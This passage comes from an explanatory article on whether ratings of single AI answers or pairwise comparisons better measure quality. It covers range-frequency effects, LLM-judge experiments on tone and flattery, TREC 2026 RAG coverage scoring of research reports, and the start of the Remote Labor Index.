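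In a chapter of *Decisions about Decisions* (2023), Sunstein concludes that judging options together and judging them alone are both unreliable, and that the right method depends on the purpose of the judgment. Someone using an AI assistant usually sees one answer, much as the customer at home hears one pair of loudspeakers. If the aim is a pleasant conversation, ratings of single answers are closer to the user's experience. But Hsee and colleagues limit their argument to choices made mainly for the experience. A patient who is happy with a wrong answer about a medicine is still at risk, and neither a high rating nor a win over another wrong answer would reveal the error.

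### Ratings of single options also depend on the others

In the purest form of separate evaluation, each person sees only one option. Evaluators rarely do this because they would need a new person for every answer. They usually ask each rater to score many answers in turn, and Hsee and colleagues point out that people who judge options in turn may remember earlier ones and compare them with the current one.

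The psychologist Allen Parducci developed range-frequency theory in the 1960s to predict how the other items in a set affect a rating. According to the theory, a rating is a compromise between two positions. The range position is how far the item lies between the worst and best in the set. The rank position is the share of the other items that it beats. If w is the weight on the range position, the formula is:

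position on the rating scale = w × range position + (1 − w) × rank position

*How many calories were in those hamburgers again?*, an article on how people remember quantities, says the theory describes such effects on evaluations well. The table applies the theory to an invented answer whose true quality is 70 out of 100. The two positions have equal weight, and raters use a scale from 1 to 5.

| Quality of all five answers in the set | Range position of the 70 | Rank position of the 70 | Predicted rating |
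|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| 10, 70, 80, 85, 90 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 65, 70, 80, 85, 90 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.9 |

The answer is the same each time, but its rating falls by more than half. The second set has the same worst and best answers as the first, but more of the others are better than the 70. The third set also leaves out the very bad answer, so the 70 is close to the bottom of the range.

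Research on computer-generated speech provides a test with real ratings. Engineers usually play listeners one recording at a time and average their scores on a scale from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) began with an earlier test in which 304 listeners had rated 187 systems, a few of which were recordings of human speech. They then ran four new tests with the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems. The 200 new listeners heard recordings from the original test, but with fewer bad ones or none.

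In the original test, no listener gave a 1 to any of the best 11 systems. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, although five of the systems were human speech. The system that came last in this new test had the largest fall in mean score, 1.28 points. In each of the other new tests, at least one system's mean score fell by about a point.

Even in the smallest test, the listeners gave high scores more often than low ones rather than spreading their ratings evenly over the scale. They seem to have kept some sense of good and bad from outside the experiment. Range-frequency theory on its own doesn't account for this, so ratings would probably fall less in practice than they do in the table above.

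Cooper and Yamagishi did not repeat the full test with the new listeners, so some of the change may be due to the different listeners. But a stricter group would probably lower all the scores, and a few rose slightly, while the systems near the bottom of each new test fell the most. Chance in the original ratings is also unlikely to explain a fall of 1.28 points. Each system had 304 of those ratings, so if individual ratings typically vary by about a point, the mean would be uncertain by only about 0.06.

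Narrowing the set also made it easier to tell good systems apart. The original test found statistically significant differences between only 2 of the 55 possible pairs among the best 11 systems. The smallest new test found 25, with only slightly more ratings per system. The narrower tests ranked the systems better, but their ratings were less useful for judging how good each system was. Cooper and Yamagishi suggest treating a pairwise comparison as the extreme case, with a set of only two.

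An unchanged product can appear to get worse as its rivals improve. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a study in which researchers retested three speech systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern ones. The old systems kept their order, but their scores fell by a full point. Tacotron 2, another speech system, scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Those three tests used different listeners, sentences and versions of the system, so the decline can't be attributed to better competition alone. Stronger rivals in a test could likewise raise the standard by which people judge an AI assistant, which would affect its ratings as described earlier.

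Including the same few examples of good and bad quality in every test only partly helps raters keep to one standard. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment that used the same examples throughout, but the scores still depended on whether most of the other recordings were good or bad.

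## Experiments that rated and ranked the same answers

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have rated and compared the same language-model answers to see whether the two methods agree. The methods often disagree, whether the judges are people or other language models. In most of these conflicts, one method produces a tie and the other a winner. Opposite verdicts are less common, but a change of tone can make them more likely.

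### Two verdicts on Alpaca's answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Judges rated single answers from 1 to 7 and also compared two answers to the same instruction, considering accuracy, coherence and harmlessness in both tasks. The researchers then turned each pair of ratings into a verdict, with the higher-rated answer winning and equal ratings counting as a tie. GPT-3.5 judged 42,000 pairs in both ways, and crowdworkers judged 500.

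| Result for each pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods gave the same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One method gave a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The methods chose opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two methods therefore conflicted on 59.4% of pairs when people judged and on 58% when GPT-3.5 did. (These totals follow from the paper's table, but its text swaps them.) The methods picked opposite winners in less than a quarter of the conflicts among people and about a sixth of GPT-3.5's. In about 60% of the remaining conflicts, the ratings tied but the comparison had a winner. When both methods produced a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time for people and slightly less often for GPT-3.5.

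Some of the conflict would have arisen even with a single method, because different crowdworkers rated and compared the answers, and people disagree about which of two similar answers is better. To measure that disagreement, Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the combined verdict of three others. They gave half a point when only one of the two verdicts was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table by the same rule gives 63.1% agreement between people's ratings and comparisons.

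So people who used different methods disagreed about as much as people who used the same one. The method may still have made a difference, because the table combines three people's judgments on each side, which should have reduced random disagreement. But much of the 59.4% probably reflects how hard it was to tell the answers apart, since one model had written them all.

GPT-3.5 produced both the ratings and the comparisons, so a change of judge can't explain the conflicts between them. It also had trouble telling the answers apart. Its instructions didn't allow ties in comparisons, and the researchers recorded a tie only when swapping the order of the answers changed its choice. That happened in 47.1% of pairs, close to the 50% that random choices would produce. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons still conflicted on half of the pairs.

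Bansal and colleagues also tried a method close to the psychologists' joint evaluation. People saw two answers together but rated each from 1 to 7 instead of choosing between them. These ratings conflicted with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, although both used the same scale. The researchers suggest that people pay attention to different qualities when they see two answers together. Without a second round of separate ratings, however, we cannot tell how much of the 58% is ordinary variation.

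In one case, the judges' written reasons show how a reversal can happen. The instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that named PersonX and PersonY only once each. Neither answer contained a blank. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the longer one, and one of them wrote that it "manages to make a riddle out of it" while the shorter one was boring. Three other people rated the longer answer alone and gave it 2, 1 and 2, mostly because it broke the rules about names and length. The shorter answer got 4, 4 and 5.

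In this example, the raters checked the answer against the instruction, while two of the comparers chose the answer that seemed clearer or more interesting. The paper's abstract mentions an opposite case, where raters favoured the denser answer and comparers favoured the more accurate one. These examples are too few to show that either method generally makes people more careful.

### Training on one method and testing on another

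Bansal and colleagues then tested whether a system's training method affects its scores. They trained two reward models, which predict how a judge would score an answer, one on GPT-3.5's ratings and the other on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca generated 64 answers, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest.

Judges compared the chosen answers with those of a fixed reference, the older OpenAI model DaVinci-003. With ties counted as half a win, people gave plain Alpaca a win rate of 33.9%. Using the reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and using the one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. People also rated each answer on its own, and the researchers counted a win whenever Alpaca's answer got a higher rating than DaVinci-003's.

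The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to plain Alpaca's win rate. The GPT-3.5 rows come from a variation that used a smaller type of reward model, RoBERTa-Large. The starting scores for those rows are plain Alpaca's from another experiment in the paper with the same judge, instructions and reference.

| Judge and method of judging | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
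|---|---|---|
| People, comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| People, ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |
| GPT-3.5, comparisons | +7.0 | +10.4 |
| GPT-3.5, ratings | +5.8 | +0.1 |

When people judged the answers, both systems improved on both measures, and only the order of the two systems differed between measures. Under ratings, their win rates were 0.7 points apart. With 553 instructions, chance alone can move a win rate by up to about 4 points in either direction, so that gap is weak evidence that one system was better.

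The results with GPT-3.5 as judge are more striking. The system trained on comparisons gained more than 10 points when GPT-3.5 compared its answers with the reference, but almost nothing when GPT-3.5 rated them. This is the closest the study comes to a model that wins more and is rated worse, although the score from ratings did not fall. That score is also a kind of win rate and ignores how far apart two ratings are, so the mean rating may have changed.

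The format of the training data does not seem to explain the result. Even when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons before training, each system still did better under the method that had supplied its training data. A reward model apparently learns what judges prefer under one method, and judges using that method then prefer the answers it selects. A developer who trains and tests on comparisons could therefore see more progress than separate ratings would show.

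### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

A developer could also raise a model's win rate by changing its style, if style affects comparisons more than ratings. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of an assertive tone, wordiness and flattery. The paper calls these distractor features because a judge should ignore them when assessing something else. The judges were four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, two small and two large.

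The judges first assessed existing answers to the MT-Bench questions. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer in each pair in one of the three styles. The researchers told it to change only the tone and leave every fact and figure alone, even the wrong ones. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

| Style added to the losing answer | Flips in comparisons | Flips in ratings |
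|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

For every style, every judge flipped far more often in comparisons than in ratings. Larger judges were not reliably harder to sway. An assertive tone flipped 42.5% of comparisons by the larger Llama model and 25.5% of those by the larger Qwen model.

Some of these flips may have been justified, because some of the original answers came from weak models such as LLaMA-13B. A rewrite by a stronger model could make those answers clearer without changing any facts. The experiment did not include a neutral rewrite, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the added style.

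In another experiment, Tripathi and colleagues avoided this problem by using answers that a program could check. They simplified 400 prompts from IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Each prompt had a question and three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. The researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all three instructions, then added one of the styles without breaking any of the instructions.

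The correct verdict was a tie. When the judges compared the answers, they could choose a tie but did so in only 2% to 7% of cases, depending on the judge. When the same judges rated the answers separately, the scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases.

Some other answers broke one, two or all three of the instructions. Both methods generally placed these below an answer that followed every instruction, especially when they broke more than one. After GPT-4 made the worse answers more assertive, the comparisons became much less accurate, particularly when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of the ratings hardly changed. An answer could therefore win a comparison because of its tone and still correctly get a lower rating.

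Tripathi and colleagues also ranked six models and rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked ones in a more assertive tone. The low-ranked models climbed sharply in the ranking from comparisons and moved less in the ranking from ratings. The ranking from ratings was therefore more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. It had placed GPT-4 among the lowest models, alongside LLaMA-13B, though GPT-4 is unlikely to have been one of the worst in a group that included two other 13-billion-parameter models, Alpaca and Vicuna.

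### Ratings can resist a change because they miss it

Ratings may also flip less often because the scale is coarse. Suppose one answer deserves a 6.2 and another a 5.8, and an assertive rewrite makes the second seem half a point better. The second answer now wins the comparison by 6.3 to 6.2. If the judge has to rate in whole numbers, both answers get a 6 before and after the rewrite. A real half-point improvement in the second answer would also leave the ratings unchanged.

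The ties between equally good answers fit this explanation as well as they fit greater resistance to style. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would have tied them all without assessing anything. The deliberately worse answers are better evidence, because such a judge could not have rated them lower. But breaking a formatting instruction is an obvious fault, so this test doesn't show how well ratings would reflect a subtle one.

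Comparisons can be much more useful than ratings when the differences between answers are subtle. When comparing answers whose ratings had tied, Landesberg's GPT-5 judge usually chose the better one. Landesberg also calculated that choosing between two answers by their ratings captured 21.1% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, while choosing by comparisons captured 61.2%.

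The difference between 35% and 9% in the MT-Bench experiment therefore probably has two causes. Ratings were less affected by tone, but they were also less sensitive to differences in general. Tripathi and colleagues did not report how often the ratings tied on those answers, which would have helped show how much each cause contributed.

### What a finer scale can fix

If coarse scales cause the conflict, a finer scale should remove it. Wang and colleagues tested this with TrustJudge, their method for reducing conflicts between ratings and comparisons. It makes use of the fact that a language model assigns a probability to each possible score before it writes one down. In an example from the paper, a judge rating a travel post about Hawaii from 1 to 5 gave a probability of about 62% to a 3 and 38% to a 4. An ordinary rating would be 3. TrustJudge instead multiplies each possible score by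 its probability and adds the results:

0.62 × 3 + 0.38 × 4 = 3.38

If a judge assigns a 95% probability to a 3 and 5% to a 4, the ordinary rating is 3, but the probability-weighted average is 3.05. TrustJudge also has the judge score answers from 1 to 100, then converts the average back to the original scale.

| Judge | Conflicts with ordinary ratings | Conflicts with TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% |
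| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |

These figures are upper limits on how often the lower-rated answer won, because a conflict here can involve a tie. They are much lower than the 58% for GPT-3.5 in the Alpaca study, which counted conflicts the same way. Wang and colleagues probably found a lower rate because they used answers from models as different as Alpaca-13B and GPT-4o, which made many pairs easier to judge.

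TrustJudge removed about 36% of the conflicts for the largest Llama model and about 20% for each of the other judges. For the largest Llama model, the averaging alone reduced conflicts to 17.1% and the 100-point scale alone to 17.9%. In a separate test with three smaller judges, the method reduced conflicts overall, but on maths questions they rose slightly, from 19.4% to 19.6%. Coarse scoring therefore causes some of the conflicts, but most remained after the correction.

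A finer scale can also turn a tie into a reversal, as happened in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025). Girrbach, Su and colleagues had 12 AI judges rate answers one at a time. The answers came from pairs in which GPT-4 had preferred one to the other. The table gives the results for one judge, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters.

| Rating of the answer that GPT-4 preferred | Scale from 1 to 5 | Scale from 1 to 10 |
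|---|---|---|
| Higher than the rejected answer's | 50.1% | 61.2% |
| Equal | 42.5% | 27.1% |
| Lower | 7.4% | 11.7% |

With the finer scale, the ratings agreed with GPT-4's preference more often, but they also contradicted it more often. Contradictions could have increased similarly under TrustJudge without showing in its total, which would still fall if the method resolved enough ties in the right direction.

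### Unstable and inflated ratings

A rating can resist an assertive tone and still be unreliable. Girrbach and colleagues had each language model judge rate the same answer 10 times, with the usual randomness in its word choice. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

Some judges also gave high ratings to the answers that GPT-4 had rejected, averaging between 7 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 10. Girrbach and colleagues see this as poor calibration, since most answers seem good when a judge reads them alone. But an answer can lose a comparison and still be good, so GPT-4's rejection doesn't prove that a 7 was too generous. Proving that would require an independent standard.

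Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, used trained assessors' grades of search results, from 0 to 3 for relevance, as the standard. Four small open models graded the same passages. Depending on the model and the set of passages, they gave a higher grade than the human assessor in 45% to 67% of cases and a lower one in 5% to 12%. When the models only had to decide whether a passage was relevant, they were still too generous in 19% to 45% of cases. An acceptability rate based on their judgments would have been far too high.

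Yu and colleagues also had the models choose between passages with different human grades, showing each pair in both orders. The models chose the worse passage both times in only 4% to 10% of pairs, and their choice changed with the order in another 24% to 45%. When a model made the same choice both times, it chose the better passage in about 85% to 93% of pairs. But when the models graded passages separately, their grades were wrong in 51% to 72% of cases and usually too high.

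AI judges can also be too strict. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), 25.4% of the human raters' scores were 4 or 5, while for five of the AI judges the share was at most 9.3% on any one trait. When the human label was one level higher, the judges' scores were only 0.29 to 0.44 of a level higher on average, compared with 0.50 when one human rater's scores were used to predict another's. If the pass mark were a 4, these judges would reject many answers that people considered good enough.

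A constant error of this kind matters less when the purpose is to rank things. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used half of a set of exam essays to estimate how strict each AI judge was, then corrected the judge's scores on the other half. The correction had no demonstrable effect on which judges agreed best with human markers. But the study found that strictness matters when someone uses the score itself, for instance to decide who passes. By the same logic, a judge that adds one point to every answer would leave the order of two models unchanged but could raise both models' acceptability rates.

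Neither rating nor direct comparison is always more accurate. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) converted AI judges' ratings of replies to hateful posts into verdicts on pairs, then checked these and the judges' direct comparisons against reference labels. Overall, the two methods showed no statistically significant difference. Many judges gave every reply the same score, so their ratings couldn't show which was better. But one judge that varied its scores, Qwen 2.5 72B, assessed coherence more accurately with ratings. Its agreement with the labels was 0.35 for ratings and 0.25 for comparisons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

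### Which errors average out

Many of the conflicts in these experiments involve random errors on pairs of similar quality. Repeating the judgments can reduce these errors. In Yagubyan's experiment, a majority vote of 11 comparisons was enough, on average, to match the verdict from all 50 with 95% probability, but the most variable questions needed 15.

Even a very inconsistent judge can produce a reasonable ranking. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six AI judges compare school texts that teachers had already ranked by how easy they were to understand. One small judge, Gemma 3 4B, gave the same verdict on only 22% of pairs when the order of the two texts was swapped, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Their final rankings still matched the teachers' almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

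This is because most of the inconsistency was on pairs that the teachers had ranked close together. A larger Gemma model kept its verdict on 57% of the quarter of pairs ranked closest together and 96% of the quarter ranked furthest apart. In the Bradley–Terry model, two texts of nearly equal strength should each win about half the time, so a changed verdict on such a pair is expected and has little effect on the ranking. Brocai and Becker found that a judge's consistency on the furthest pairs was a strong predictor of its ranking accuracy, while its consistency on the closest pairs was not. They accept that close pairs matter more when the aim is to separate leading models of similar quality.

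A preference for a confident tone is different, because it can favour the same model on every prompt. Suppose two models each win half of their comparisons. One then adopts an assertive tone that turns 35% of its losses into wins, as in the MT-Bench experiment, and keeps all its earlier wins. Its win rate rises to 67.5%, a lead of about 127 Elo points. If the tone reversed only 9% of its losses, as it did with ratings, the win rate would be 54.5% and the lead about 31 points. Adding more prompts would make both estimates more precise but would not remove the advantage from tone.

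## Research reports at TREC 2026 that readers preferred although they covered less

The experiments described so far mostly used short answers, and AI judges made many of the comparisons. In a 2026 evaluation of long research reports, people made the comparisons, and each report also received a score for how many required facts it contained. On the first set of topics, readers preferred one system's reports to another's, although the preferred reports contained fewer of those facts.

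The evaluation took place at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where research groups test their search systems on shared tasks. NIST's *Call for Participation* lists seven areas for 2026, including retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and writes an answer from what it finds. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes that year's rules. Each system received 119 requests, averaging 83 words, and searched about 553 million documents. For each request, it wrote a report of up to 1,024 words with citations. The rules rewarded reports for winning pairwise comparisons, covering the required facts and citing documents that supported their claims.

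### From a list of facts to a coverage score

Coverage scoring dates from a TREC question-answering task in 2003. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. An assessor reads documents relevant to a request and lists the facts that belong in an answer. Facts that a good answer must contain are "vital", and useful but inessential facts are "okay". For each answer, the assessor then marks every fact as supported, partly supported or not supported. A language model can do either step.

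The strict version of the score gives no credit for partial support:

vital coverage = vital facts fully supported ÷ all vital facts

overall coverage = facts fully supported ÷ all facts

Pradeep and colleagues illustrate this with an answer about how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. The table shows five facts from the list and a language model's verdict on each.

| Fact | Importance | Verdict |
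|---|---|---|
| African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Supported |
| They waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | Not supported |
| They exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partly supported |
| Their involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | Vital | Supported |
| Their trade led to more slavery within Africa | Okay | Partly supported |

If these five facts were the whole list, the answer's vital coverage would be 2 out of 4, or 0.50, and its overall coverage would be 2 out of 5, or 0.40. A system's score is its mean coverage over all requests.

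Coverage is criterion-referenced, but it is not an acceptability rate, because TREC sets no pass mark. TREC averages the coverage of all reports instead of counting those that include every vital fact, even though the definition of a vital fact, taken literally, implies that a report missing even one cannot be good. The score also ignores how well a report reads, and adding padding or mistakes to the required facts doesn't lower it.

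### Two systems from one team

A team based at RMIT University in Melbourne entered seven systems. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, including human comparisons for two of the systems. One used GLM-5, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol, a proprietary OpenAI model.

Both systems worked out what the report should contain, searched repeatedly, saved useful passages and wrote the report from them. They differed in more than the model, so a win for one system can't be attributed to its model alone. The GLM-5 system merged the results of a keyword search and a search by meaning into one ranking, while the Sol system ran the two searches separately. The GLM-5 system also made fewer searches, about 13 per report compared with 31, and its reports cost an estimated $0.52 each compared with $2.82.

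The organisers evaluated the reports in two batches and converted the assessors' verdicts in each batch into Bradley–Terry scores. GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, determined which facts each report supported. The table shows the results for both batches, using the fact lists that people wrote.

| Measure | GLM-5 system, batch 1 | Sol system, batch 1 | GLM-5 system, batch 2 | Sol system, batch 2 |
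|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison score | 1212.8 | 1062.7 | 1049.0 | 1124.7 |
| Coverage of vital facts | 0.853 | 0.892 | 0.550 | 0.684 |
| Coverage of all facts | 0.821 | 0.887 | 0.605 | 0.702 |

### The first batch

For the first batch of 17 topics, assessors judged the reports as a whole. The GLM-5 system finished 150 points ahead of the Sol system, which would mean winning about 70% of their comparisons if the scores follow the usual Elo scale. It also did better on 13 of the topics.

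Zendel and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the lead by taking the difference between the two systems' comparison results on each topic. If the assessors had no real preference, each difference would be equally likely to favour either system, and a result at least as lopsided as the observed one would occur only 0.6% of the time (p = 0.006).

The Sol system nevertheless had higher coverage than the GLM-5 system, and its score of 0.892 for vital facts tied for the best in the track. The GLM-5 system's coverage still compared well with the track's medians of 0.716 for vital facts and 0.733 for all facts.

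The two measures conflicted most clearly on topic 68, on school safety. The GLM-5 report covered 25% of the vital facts and 33.3% of all facts, while the Sol report covered 75% and 83.3%. Yet the GLM-5 report won 13 comparisons and lost 1, while the Sol report won 6, tied 2 and lost 6. These records don't mirror each other, so the assessors must also have compared the two reports with those of other systems.

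The fractions are consistent with a list of only six facts, four of them vital. On such a list, the GLM-5 report would fully support one vital fact and the Sol report three. Because the score is strict, the GLM-5 report could have partly covered all the other facts without getting credit for them.

Topic 68 accounts for most of the gap in mean vital coverage. The difference of 0.5 on that topic, averaged over 17 topics, contributes 0.029 of the 0.039 gap. On the other 16 topics, the Sol system's lead in vital coverage averages about 0.01. Its lead in overall coverage depends less on Topic 68 and averages about 0.04 without it. The first batch is therefore good evidence that assessors preferred the GLM-5 reports, but much weaker evidence that those reports generally left out more essential information.

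### Listing the facts before comparing

The second batch had 25 different topics and a different procedure. Before comparing any reports, the assessors used source documents to list the facts an answer should contain. This time the Sol system scored about 76 points higher in the comparisons, and it again had the higher coverage. The preference was not statistically significant when Zendel and colleagues analysed it by topic (p = 0.110).

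Hsee's evaluability hypothesis suggests that assessors who have listed the facts should give more weight to completeness, because a list makes omissions easier to notice. This might shift their preferences toward the Sol system.

The results fit this prediction but do not test it, because the topics changed along with the procedure. The Sol system's lead in vital coverage was also much larger in the second batch (0.134 compared with 0.039). Assessors might have preferred its reports on these topics even if they hadn't written a list.

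A technical failure on topic 65, about rules for using AI in hiring, also hurt the GLM-5 system. It had written a 922-word draft and was asked in the review stage to add a citation to the first sentence. The model returned only the corrected sentence, and the team's software accepted those 21 words as the finished report. That report covered none of the facts, while the Sol report covered them all. This failure accounts for 0.04 of the 0.134 gap in vital coverage.

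The GLM-5 system lost all eight of its comparisons on that topic, which count the same as eight narrow defeats.

The second result was not significant by itself, but the swing between the batches is too large to dismiss as chance. Its cause is hard to determine because the two TREC batches were not set up to isolate the effect of listing facts. An experiment could do that by giving the same reports to two randomly chosen groups of assessors and asking only one group to write a list first.

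### Were the preferred reports easier to read?

Zendel and colleagues suspected that assessors liked the GLM-5 reports because they were easier to read. They measured readability on the 17 first-batch topics with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses word and sentence length to estimate how many years of US schooling a reader needs.

| Average per report | GLM-5 system | Sol system |
|---|---|---|
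| Reading grade | 15.7 | 22.2 |
| Words per sentence | 21.8 | 34.9 |
| Words | 805 | 951 |
| References | 16.6 | 28.9 |

A grade of 15.7 corresponds to the later years of a university degree, while 22.2 is beyond any normal course of study. Most of the difference comes from sentence length, and each extra word per sentence adds 0.39 to the grade. The GLM-5 report was easier to read on every one of the 17 topics.

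Zendel and colleagues found no clear sign that the GLM-5 system won by more on topics where its advantage in readability was greater, as it should have if readability drove the preference. The correlation was 0.27, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). Differences in length did not predict the preference either (correlation −0.15, p = 0.56).

This test could have missed a real effect. With 17 topics, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant. Readers may also find any report above a certain grade tiresome, in which case the difference between grades 20 and 24 would matter little. The GLM-5 report was easier to read on every topic, so the test couldn't show what happens when the Sol report is easier. Structure, tone or the way the reports handled uncertainty could explain the preference just as well as readability.

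Readability alone also does not easily explain the second batch. The same two systems wrote those reports, and the GLM-5 reports were shorter on average over all 119 topics, so they were probably still easier to read. Yet the GLM-5 system did not come out ahead in that batch. Readability could still explain both results if assessors with a list of facts in mind cared less about style.

### People compared the reports, but an AI model scored them

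The first batch does not show that people prefer one report when they compare and another when they rate, because nobody asked the assessors to rate the reports one at a time. People compared the reports, while GPT-6.1 Sol decided which facts each report contained. The assessors could also consider anything about a report, while the model only checked it against a list. Any of these differences could have produced the split.

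*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of that year's evaluation in which NIST's human assessors marked the facts themselves. A year earlier, Pradeep and colleagues had compared human and AI marking on reports for 56 topics. For 36 of those topics, people had edited an AI-written list of facts. The assessors found 35.6% of these facts fully supported, while GPT-4o, working from the same lists, found 27.2% fully supported and marked many more as partly supported.

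Strict scoring could affect the order of the two RMIT systems if GPT-6.1 Sol more often withheld full credit from the GLM-5 system's shorter, plainer statements, even where a human reader would have found the fact. The scoring model may also be biased towards the Sol system, since the model behind that system comes from the same company. We can't tell from the published results whether either effect occurred.

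Pradeep and colleagues found that AI marking usually ranked whole systems in nearly the same order as human marking, but was less reliable for ranking the reports on a single topic. When AI marking replaced human marking but the lists stayed the same, the rankings for single topics had an average Kendall's tau of 0.66. This is a reason to trust the averages over 17 topics more than the figures for topic 68.

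Coverage scores also depend on who wrote the list. The organisers scored the second batch against lists written by AI models as well. On those lists, the Sol system's vital coverage was 0.649 and the GLM-5 system's was 0.288, so the gap grew from 0.134 to 0.361 even though the reports were the same. Longer reports also had more of an advantage under the AI-written lists. The average correlation between length and coverage within a topic was 0.72, compared with 0.42 in the first batch.

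Before the conference, the RMIT team had an AI judge rate the overall quality of reports on other topics from 0 to 3. The GLM-5 system averaged 1.47 on one set of 15 topics and 1.33 on another, while the team's systems based on GPT-5.6 models scored between 1.87 and 2.33. So the GLM-5 system also did worse on an absolute rating that covered more than facts, although the judge was still a language model.

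### A smaller split during development

During development, another of the team's systems received a higher average rating but won fewer comparisons after a change, with the same judge and topics. The system had run keyword searches and searches by meaning separately, and the team changed it to merge the two kinds of results. On 15 topics, its average rating from GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 2.267 to 2.333 out of 3. The same model also compared its reports with those of an early version of the Sol system that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and its win rate fell from 40.0% to 33.3%.

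Both changes are small. With whole-number ratings, an increase of 0.067 in the mean of 15 ratings is one point on one topic, the smallest possible increase. The judge compared each pair of reports twice, once in each order, for a total of 30 comparisons. Wins fell from 12 to 10, and one topic could also have caused that drop. Even if the 30 comparisons had been independent, chance could move a win rate of this size by about 17 percentage points in either direction.

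On a second set of 15 topics, the changed system was again rated higher, 2.333 against 2.133. Its lower win rate on the first 15 topics was probably noise, because larger samples did not show the same fall. The team later had GPT-5.6 Luna compare the two versions directly on all 119 test topics, and they were almost level, with 58 wins, 57 losses and 4 ties. Against a system supplied by the organisers, the changed version won 84.9% of the time and the original 83.6%.

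### Looking for the same pattern elsewhere

Results from earlier years of the track can't be used to check this pattern directly. Side-by-side comparisons by people appear neither in the TREC RAG Track website's outline of the 2024 and 2025 tasks nor in the evaluation described by Upadhyay and colleagues.

In 2026, Irankhah and colleagues at Yale anticipated that coverage scores and side-by-side comparisons could conflict, because coverage scoring rewards reports packed with facts, while someone comparing two reports may also value good organisation and direct advice. Their own system did poorly on both measures. Its comparison scores were 975 and 940, below those of both RMIT systems, and its vital coverage in the first batch was 0.536, well below the median. The system turned extracted facts into separate sentences with little to connect them, so this result shows only that a report can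 be both hard to follow and incomplete.

On the website Search Arena, users compare answers from two systems that search the web. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to list the relevant facts for about 5,100 of these comparisons and score how well each answer covered them, with some credit for partial support. Very close scores counted as ties. In the 3,475 comparisons where users chose a winner, the winning answer scored higher on coverage in 54%, the losing answer scored higher in 24%, and the scores tied in the rest.

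Conflicts were somewhat more common when a request was ambiguous. For example, one user typed only "Potatoes". One answer covered their history and nutritional value, and the other covered varieties and ways to cook them. The user chose the second, although the first had the higher coverage score. A list of facts measures completeness only if its author correctly guessed what the user wanted to know.

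Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 compare the answers without a list of facts. It then chose the same answer as the user more often, in about 66% of cases, but also the opposite answer more often, in about 32%, because it rarely declared a tie. Leaving out ties, GPT-4.1's choices matched those of the website's users 70% of the time when it checked answers for facts and 68% when it compared them directly. Since the method made little difference there, some of the conflict at TREC may also come from differences between human and AI judges, whichever method each used.

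## The Remote Labor Index, which reports both kinds of score

In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators both compare the work and score it, whereas at TREC people compared the reports and a language model scored their coverage. The index tests AI agents, which are language models equipped to use a computer, on freelance projects such as animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) on behalf of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company.

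### Two questions about the same work

The index has 240 projects, most of them past jobs by freelancers on the website Upwork. Each comes with a written brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The index includes only projects where a reasonable client would accept the professional's work, and a client had paid for the work in most of them.

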